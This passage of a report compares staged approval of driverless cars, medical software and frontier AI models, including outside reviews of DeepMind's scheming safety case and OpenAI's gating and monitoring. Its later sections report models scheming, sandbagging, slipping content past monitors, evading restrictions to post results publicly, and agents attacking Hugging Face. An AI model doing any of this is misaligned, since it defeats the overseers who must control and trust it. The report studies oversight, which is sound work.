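NASA accepted two weaknesses in the boosters based on conflicting assumptions about the secondary O-ring. In December 1982, Marshall stopped classifying that ring as a reliable backup, because the joint could open under pressure and leave the ring unable to seal. NASA then waived its requirement that the joint survive a single failure. Yet by early 1985, Thiokol was justifying erosion of the primary ring partly by arguing that the secondary ring would work. Each decision might have seemed tolerable to someone who wasn't considering the other, and several documents still described the field joint as having a backup long after Marshall had changed the classification.

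In a hypothetical case where each ring fails on one launch in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail on one launch in 10,000. If cold weather stiffens both rings so that they always fail together, both fail on one launch in 100. An engineer who assessed each ring separately would find a failure rate of one in 100 either way.

A control for one problem can worsen another. Marshall raised the air pressure it used to check the nozzle joints for leaks, because putty could hide a faulty ring at lower pressures. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the ring. The share of flights with damage at a nozzle joint rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after the first increase, and to 88 per cent after the second. Other changes to the boosters may have contributed, but NASA and Thiokol knew that the check could cause erosion. Mulloy nevertheless cited the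 check as a reason for confidence in the later flights.

Two safety documents at Los Alamos conflicted. The transport analysis assumed that packages would never contain chemicals that react with each other. The rules for the laboratory's waste facility required staff to remove any such package immediately, which would require a truck. A reviewer who read only one of the documents would have had no reason to object.

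The safeguard is to have somebody review all the open items, waivers and temporary controls together. MOD's questions about caveats and DOE's warning about long lists of conditions both encourage this. There is very little evidence that either works, partly because prevented accidents leave no record. A more specific rule would be easier to test, such as one requiring each waiver to name every other control it relies on and to lapse if one of those controls is later weakened. If Thiokol had been required to write "this depends on the secondary ring" beside its case for accepting erosion, a reviewer could have compared that sentence with the 1982 classification.

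## AI systems already approved in stages

Two kinds of AI system, driverless vehicles and medical software, already need a public authority's approval before they go into wide use. California approves driverless vehicles one stage at a time. The FDA can approve medical software together with a plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without applying again.

### California's three permits

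California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may operate automated vehicles on the state's public roads. It adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) sets out the sequence for driverless vehicles. A company first tests with a safety driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. It then tests with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally applies for deployment, which means operating outside a testing programme.

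| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles a car must already have driven | None on public roads | 50,000 with a safety driver | A further 50,000 without one |
| Miles a heavy truck must already have driven | None on public roads | 500,000 with a safety driver | A further 500,000 without one |
| May the company charge passengers? | No | No | Yes, with separate state permission |
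| How long the permit lasts | Two years | Two years | No fixed end |

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* require the manufacturer to send the DMV a "comprehensive description" of its safety case at every stage, which the DMV may show to outside experts. The earlier rules relied more on the manufacturer's word. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reported that a manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its vehicle and was satisfied that the vehicle was safe to deploy. The manufacturer must still certify this, but must now also explain why it believes the vehicle is safe.

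California's DMV must approve a complete application to deploy autonomous vehicles if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules do not define "unreasonable". Britain's gross disproportion test is also vague, but under it an operator at least knows to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it.

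The company proposes limits on where and when its vehicles will drive, such as certain streets in dry weather at up to 35 miles per hour. These limits are called the operational design domain. To deploy, the company must certify that the vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. This kind of limit is better than the 737 MAX's anti-ice instruction because no pilot or driver has to remember it. But it works only for conditions the vehicle can detect, and the thickness of fog may be harder to detect accurately than the vehicle's location.

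California's rules set no standard cap on the number of vehicles at any stage. The fee for a driverless testing permit covers ten vehicles, and the company can add more for $50 per ten. Unlike FDA's staged device trials, which limit how many people are exposed to the risk, California's permits mainly limit the conditions of exposure. The DMV can order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or the return of a safety driver, but it usually does so in response to a problem.

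A company with a permit needs fresh approval before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher;
- a new area;
- different days or hours;
- the removal of a restriction;
- a new make or model of vehicle.

For cars, the company must generally drive another 25,000 test miles before it applies. New driving software isn't on the list, so a company can apparently replace it without asking first, provided the cars keep to the same roads, speeds and hours and the update adds no undisclosed function. The DMV also requires companies to certify that they will update the software when needed for safety. Requiring approval for each update could delay urgent repairs, but a bad update could make every car in a fleet more dangerous at once.

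### What 50,000 miles can show

American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the calculation used for device trials puts the upper bound on its crash rate at about one per 16,700 miles, some 30 times the human average. A truck that drives 500,000 miles without a crash could still crash three times as often as the average human driver.

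Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that it was no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes a similar objection to the thresholds, citing research that put the necessary distance at hundreds of millions of miles or far more. The law firm adds that California will be the only state to require a specific number.

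The thresholds still have some use. The company has to spread the miles throughout its operational design domain, not drive them all on one quiet road. It must also report collisions, hard braking and every time a safety driver took over because the system failed. Those events are much more common than serious crashes, so 50,000 miles may be enough to expose a system that fails often. But the mileage rules do not mention software versions. If a company replaces its software halfway through, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the car it wants approved.

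The truck rules are now in use. Dnistran reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test heavy trucks, with safety drivers (*Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*). Popa (2026) reports that the permits came days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed (*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

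Kodiak also hopes to start driverless long-haul operations by the end of 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports the company's claim that its safety case for these operations is 93 per cent complete. That figure is of little use to an approver, because the missing 7 per cent could be paperwork or the evidence that a truck stops safely when its brakes fail.

Other states require less than California does. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* quotes a lawyer who contrasts California's permits with the approach of at least 26 other states. Congress could also override California's rules. According to Sidley, the proposed SELF-DRIVE Act would stop states from restricting an automated driving system once its manufacturer has developed a safety case. On that description, having a safety case would matter more than whether any regulator had found it convincing.

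### Cruise

Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, went through California's stages under the earlier rules. It began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, at first only at night and in part of San Francisco. A separate regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, gave it permission to charge. According to Inside Global Tech, the 2026 rules do not change the commission's requirements for robotaxis.

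On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire and transport officials had objected because driverless cars had been stopping in traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

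On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, but struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor crash is sensible, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another. In this case the safety feature caused further injury because the software did not recognise that someone was under the car.

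Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had intended to show all of it but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Under either account, nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, although more than 100 employees knew about it.

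The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the DMV had effectively sent it back to the first stage.

Cruise halted driverless operations across the country within days and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company then dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

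When Cruise recalled the software, it estimated that a similar accident might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, 50,000 miles of driverless testing would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the fault, so testing to California's present thresholds would almost certainly have missed it. A specific test might have found it, such as putting a dummy under a stationary car and checking whether the car stayed still, but someone would have had to think of that hazard first.

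The early stages of a staged approval are useful only if the approver learns what went wrong during them. California's DMV may suspend a deployment permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and companies must send it their full federal crash reports. The rules require each car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but this leaves a gap in the technical evidence, because the worst part of the Cruise crash came after the collision. The DMV can ask for more, but it would be safer to make every car keep recording until it has stopped for good and staff have confirmed that nobody is trapped.

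### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent longer in testing than Cruise. California gave Waymo a driverless testing permit in October 2018 but did not let it charge for driverless rides until the August 2023 vote, almost five years later. Cruise took less than two years to get from the same kind of permit to permission to charge. Comparing two companies can't show that a slower progression is safer, since their technology and management also differed.

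Waymo has published much more evidence than the permits require. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

These differences are too large to dismiss, even though the study came from Waymo. The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the count of Waymo's own crashes, because the researchers had to adjust for minor crashes that people do not report to the police. Most of the driving was on city streets, so the results do not show how the cars perform at motorway speeds. At the human rate, about 0.7 deaths would be expected over 56.7 million miles, too few to tell whether Waymo prevents them.

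A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after several incidents in which its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Those incidents would barely have changed its crash rate, because a car can pass a stopped bus many times without hitting a child. An approver should therefore count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes. California's new notices of noncompliance, which police officers can issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, may help approvers do this.

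### Approving changes to medical software in advance

A manufacturer usually needs FDA's permission again to change a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that a company retrains as new data arrive. The 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval for drugs also gave FDA explicit power to authorise predetermined change control plans. FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

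The plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a modification protocol, which covers the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results will count as a pass, and how it will release the update. Finally, in an impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes might affect one another, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

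FDA reviews the plan and the device together. After that, if the manufacturer follows the protocol, it can release any update the plan covers without a new application. The approach resembles the NRC's combined licence for reactors, in which the company and the regulator agree on the tests before construction.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the company to retrain the software on images from more hospitals and to support two named scanner models. To pass, the updated software must detect at least 94 per cent of collapsed lungs in a test set and not do noticeably worse for either sex or any age group.

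| Proposed update | Can the company release it under the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retrained software that passes every test | Yes |
| Retrained software that does much worse in women | No, because it failed the protocol |
| Support for one of the two named scanners, after passing | Yes |
| A lower pass mark of 90 per cent | No, because this changes the plan itself |
| Detection of pneumonia as well | No, because the plan covers only collapsed lungs |
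| Diagnosis without a radiologist | No, because this is a new use |

The last three would need a new submission. The company could keep working on the version that failed in women and release it once it passed.

The reliability of the pass mark depends on the size of the test set and how often the company reuses it. Suppose the set contains 200 collapsed lungs, and a retrained version detects 92 per cent of collapsed lungs in general use, which is below the standard. It would still have about an 18 per cent chance of reaching 94 per cent on the test. If the company tried five such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be about 63 per cent. The real figure would be lower because results on the same images would not be fully independent. However, the company could also learn the quirks of a test set that it used repeatedly. A reviewer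 should ask how many attempts the plan allows and when the company must collect new test images.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these plans work. FDA's public summaries can show which devices have a plan and what changes it allows, but manufacturers keep the test results for later updates in their own records. A count of authorised plans therefore measures how popular they are with manufacturers. To judge the plans' effect on safety, outsiders would need FDA to publish how many updates passed or failed, and how many the manufacturer later had to withdraw.

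California requires a vehicle company to get permission before driving in a new city, but apparently not before replacing its software. The FDA requires the X-ray company to test each new version against an agreed standard, but the company could install an approved version in hundreds of hospitals at once. An approver could combine these methods by requiring each update to pass fixed tests and then run on a small part of the fleet, or in a few hospitals, before everyone receives it.

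### A defined task and a measurable failure

Like frontier AI models, driverless cars and diagnostic software learn much of their behaviour from data, so engineers cannot predict every response by reading the code. Companies update all three often, and a fault in one update can reach every user. Regulators also depend on the developer for much of the evidence, which is how the DMV was misled about Cruise.

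The main difference from a frontier model is that the car and the X-ray software each have a defined task. The car has to reach its destination without hurting anyone or breaking traffic laws. The X-ray software has to find collapsed lungs, and a panel of radiologists or a more detailed scan can usually establish whether it was right. People have done both jobs for decades, so the approver can compare each system's performance with theirs. A frontier model might draft contracts and write computer code, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.

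Failures are also easier to count for specialised systems. Crashes per million miles and missed diagnoses per thousand patients are both well-defined rates. A general-purpose model's answer about a chemical may help a student but endanger the public if a poisoner reads it, and the developer may never learn which happened. A rate of harmful answers per million would also count a rude reply and help with a weapon equally unless someone weighted them by severity.

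Some uses of a general-purpose model are much closer to the X-ray example. If a hospital uses one only to summarise discharge notes, doctors can compare a sample of summaries with the originals and count the serious omissions. The hospital could set a pass mark, begin with one ward and repeat the test after every update. Those results would support using the model for discharge notes in that hospital, but would provide almost no evidence of what the same model might do for someone trying to break into the hospital's computers.

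## What is missing from published AI safety cases

A hospital can check a model's summaries of discharge notes against the originals, but the company that built the model may have to argue something much broader, such as that the model could not cause a disaster even if it tried. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in a 2025 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues.

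DeepMind's safety case for Gemini concerned scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while deceiving the people who oversee it. DeepMind argued that Gemini lacked the ability to do severe harm even if it had such aims, and did not try to prove that it had none. In April 2026, a team led by safety researcher Stephen Barrett published an outside review of the argument, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

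### Two abilities and sixteen tests

DeepMind's argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, so it cannot cause severe harm.

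If sabotage requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one can't carry it out. DeepMind supported the claim that both are necessary partly by comparing AI with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. It supported the claim that its model lacks these abilities with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test checked whether the model could cover its tracks, and another whether it could get forbidden content past a monitor.

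The findings on the two abilities come from the same kind of test, so neither is an independent backup for the other. A model that deliberately performed badly (sandbagging) could invalidate both at once, much as cold weather could disable both of the shuttle's O-rings.

### What the reviewers did

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop. Reviewers who use it look for "defeaters", which are doubts that could overturn a claim.

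The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. Two of them later checked the logic of one branch each and criticised each other's work. The team also listed ways an AI model inside Google might cause harm, and wrote counter-cases against the most important parts of the argument.

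Before the project began, DeepMind explained what its main claim was meant to cover, and it had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review includes no reply from the company. But DeepMind had already admitted several weaknesses in its own paper, including that an AI might act too fast for its overseers and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight.

### What they found

Some of the gaps are in DeepMind's claim itself. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also did not say whether the claim covered the bare model or the model with its tools and memory. It limited the case to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, a company of about 185,000 people.

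The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. Neither company's staff had hidden anything. Both incidents show one harmful change getting past ordinary controls, although Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Because both were accidents, they count most strongly against DeepMind's broad claim that the model "could not cause severe harm", and are weaker evidence about whether a model could scheme for long without getting caught.

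The eleven awareness tasks covered less than their number suggests. Nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its work, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each distinct test were a random sample of the situations in which awareness matters, and the model failed every one, we could conclude from eleven tests, with 95 per cent confidence, that it could handle at most 24 per cent of those situations. With three tests, the limit rises to 63 per cent.

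Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim, and two others gave weak evidence against it. In one of these two, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time, although this may reflect persuasion more than stealth.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked abilities that would matter in real use. A deployed model might learn about its surroundings from its instructions, its memory or a careless employee. It might also combine several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one, which would require less stealth in any single step.

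The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and being open about many of the doubts. They also thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. Developers that publish less have given outsiders less to criticise, so DeepMind's case may well be better than most.

### Was it meant to support a release?

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or wrote it as research. The model card, a public document describing the model, cites the case. But a later version of DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers thought of fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to preventing regulation.

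The reviewers judged DeepMind's published safety case by the standard for a deployment decision. By that standard, it should have come with a record of hazards, a target for tolerable risk and an estimate of the remaining risk. Nobody would expect all of this from a research prototype. The review is therefore good evidence that the published case could not justify a release by itself, but it does not show that DeepMind relied on the case to decide on a release. DeepMind could have avoided the confusion with a sentence stating what the case was for.

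### How serious the gaps are

The April review rated the overall stakes as high but did not rate each gap. In August, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) rated the gaps individually, reusing DeepMind's argument for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

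They listed 18 doubts about RobotCorp's case, of which they rated six high and ten moderate. Eleven of the 18 concerned the argument inherited from DeepMind. Three of those were rated high:

- The model might recognise a test and change its behaviour.
- Both inability findings depend on the same method.
- Tools, memory and accumulated context might give the model stealth that it lacked during testing.

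These ratings probably understate the problem for DeepMind's own case, because RobotCorp planned to rely mainly on controls over the AI agent. Barrett and colleagues wrote that many of the doubts would be fatal to an argument based on inability alone. However, Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both papers, so the ratings are not an independent second opinion.

RobotCorp could not simply reuse DeepMind's case because it wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The case also relied on oversight inside DeepMind, which a customer does not get when it buys the model. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply the equivalent of the application conditions used in railway signalling, so that customers know what they must do for the developer's safety claims to hold.

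The team first narrowed the decision to whether product developers could use the agent, then gave up on approving its use at all. By the end of the exercise, the question was only whether to pay for more controls and evidence that might support a later deployment.

### What AI researchers left behind

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers took the name, basic idea and diagrams of safety cases from older industries, and cited those industries' experience as justification. That justification fails if the researchers leave out the practices that made safety cases useful.

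In their view, the main omission is work done during development. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests before release are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases have mostly relied on tests that found no dangerous behaviour in the finished model. They contain much less about choices of training data, the company's safety culture, or keeping the case up to date until the model is retired. They also rarely start with a systematic search for hazards.

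A safety case that argues from inability can partly justify leaving out the training history, because how the company trained a model does not matter if the model truly cannot do something. But tests can rarely establish that, and the training history could fill in some of what they miss. For example, a developer that had removed instructions for making nerve agents from the training data would have a reason, beyond a low test score, to expect that the model does not know how to make them.

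Feakins and colleagues sketch a case of their own. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it considers two hazards:

- deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

For each hazard, controls are sought during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons hazards, the developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add further safeguards because refusal training is imperfect. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

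This structure is better than DeepMind's because it does not depend on one kind of evidence. But it is an illustration that covers two hazards and takes its evidence from existing research papers, so it does not show that any particular model is safe. Some of that evidence also has the weakness that the DeepMind reviewers found. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on a training method that cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, but a model that hid its scheming better during tests could produce the same result.

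Published AI safety cases also have trouble with the most extreme risks. Even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the calculated risk infinite. They suggest that Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test helps, but it is hard to see how. Under that test, a developer can reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the expected harm it would avert. If that harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate, and the developer would have to adopt every measure that reduced the risk at all. Developers need a finite estimate of the harm before they can use the test to decide when to stop.

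Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are similar to safety cases. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them with more access than the DeepMind reviewers had. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its report. The company argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible".

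METR (2026) reached the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, which suggested that the tests might have missed more. Anthropic sent a revised report three weeks after the first version, and METR expected the public version to resemble it.

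METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious harm but much weaker evidence against slow sabotage, and it could not have existed on the day of release.

In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned evidence from a survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, which Anthropic's argument had missed.

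Outside review is still optional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not.

### Sorting the gaps

Most of these gaps fit the five kinds that apply to any safety case.

| Kind of gap | Example | Could a dated task close it? |
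|---|---|---|
| A control not yet installed | RobotCorp's new checks on AI-written code | Partly. Engineers can build them, but for at least one check no precedent shows how well it should work. |
| A claim without enough evidence | DeepMind compared the model with very few people | Yes. It could test more people. |
| A claim without enough evidence | Low test scores are meant to show that an ability is absent | No. This needs better science. |
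| An error in the analysis | DeepMind's main claim is broader than its argument | Yes. It could narrow the claim. |
| A hazard nobody has identified | Anthropic's argument missed faster research before full automation | Partly. Anthropic can analyse this hazard but cannot prove that no others remain. |
| A fact that only operation can reveal | Staff may check AI less carefully as they come to trust it | No. Someone has to watch for it during use. |

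The DeepMind reviewers found another hazard that could take months to appear. A misaligned model that helps write Google's safety software could leave small blind spots in it that a more capable successor might exploit. They rated the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. A search for such hazards can have a deadline, but meeting it would not show that all of them had been found.

Undefined terms need to be resolved before any of the five kinds, because nobody can say what evidence is missing until DeepMind decides what counts as severe harm and which system it is assessing. DeepMind could write those definitions in a few weeks, but they might show that it needs different tests. DOE treats a similar fault as a reason to refuse approval, when a description lacks the detail analysts need to identify all the hazards.

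Other evidence gaps could be closed with ordinary work. DeepMind could run its tests with the model's tools and memory available, add awareness tasks that last several sessions, and measure how often human reviewers catch harmful code. It could also try harder to draw out hidden abilities and examine the model's internal workings for signs of sandbagging. Researchers already have some methods for both.

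Published AI safety cases lack a method for establishing that a dangerous ability is absent. Engineers often want systems that could cause severe harm to have about a one in a billion chance of failure. By the calculation used for device trials, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. Even that would prove little if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Researchers also have no agreed way to decide how much situational awareness is dangerous, so a developer that promised to set a pass mark by next June might have to choose one arbitrarily.

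Inability arguments may soon stop working for the most capable models. Barrett and colleagues point to the stealth and awareness OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A developer could instead argue that the model's aims are safe wherever customers use it, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that does this. That leaves arguments based on controls, which each customer would have to build and test for itself.

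## How AI developers stage training, internal use and release

OpenAI applies different controls to a model at each of three stages, which its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, calls research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, the model is trained behind barriers. OpenAI's staff then use it in their own work, and customers get it last. OpenAI writes the rules for each stage and judges whether a model has met them, and it earns money from the models that pass.

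### Three stages and the protections at each

OpenAI combines four kinds of protection. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that judge whether a request or an action looks dangerous. Monitoring looks for strange behaviour so that somebody can step in. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) sets out which of these OpenAI mainly relies on at each stage:

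| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, who train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in ordinary work outside the isolated systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce. These models have not finished the safety training and reviews that a product needs. Researchers also use them in unusually demanding ways, such as having 10,000 agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) work together on one mathematical problem.

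Internal deployment at OpenAI is a big step because the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests how well aligned the model is and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. It also installs the classifiers it uses for public releases, which block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Before external deployment, it runs more evaluations and automated attacks on its safeguards, and publishes the results. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

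A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to each new stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The review resembles a hold point in nuclear construction, except that the company itself decides whether to proceed.

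### What a limited stage can reveal

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model exposed faults that the company's tests had missed. The model could work alone for very long periods, and it kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks acceptable. When engineers replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

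This is fairly good evidence for starting small. OpenAI found problems it had not thought to test for, and found them before any customer had the model. But restricting who could use the model did not keep its actions inside the company. In one internal evaluation, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but it got past its restrictions and submitted them to a public website. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen and used the work. If a model can reach the internet, limiting it to 50 employees gives much less protection than the FDA gets by limiting an implant trial to 50 patients, because an implant can do little harm to anyone else.

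### What OpenAI wants to see before a training run continues

The strongest models go through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. A long run can change the model's behaviour, so a review done at the start may be out of date by the middle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

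OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation, so on 28 September no run had to wait for one. It doubted that such a case could soon be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

The company had already set more definite requirements in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August:

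- Code that a model has written must run in stronger isolation.
- Network controls must be designed so that one compromised part does not by itself open a way to the internet.
- Monitoring must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.
- Monitoring must cover all use of tools by Astra, the next flagship model, whatever the purpose.
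- If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to cut that cost, which is a reason to have someone outside the research teams check that the monitoring is still running.

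OpenAI has since begun enforcing part of its approval process in software. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. The software that runs the model must get permission from a central service, the Control Room, before the model produces any output. If the Control Room fails, frontier research stops until it recovers. Researchers in a hurry can't easily forget this pre-start condition. The software can confirm that someone approved a justification, but a person still has to judge whether the justification is sound.

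### The August pause

OpenAI's gates had their first serious test after July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The dates in news reports are easy to misread, because the company usually announced a pause well after it had begun. OpenAI's own posts give this order:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability |
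| 18 August | It announced the two-week pause and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | It placed Astra at the Critical level and announced a restricted release |
| 20 September | It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 1 October | It resumed |

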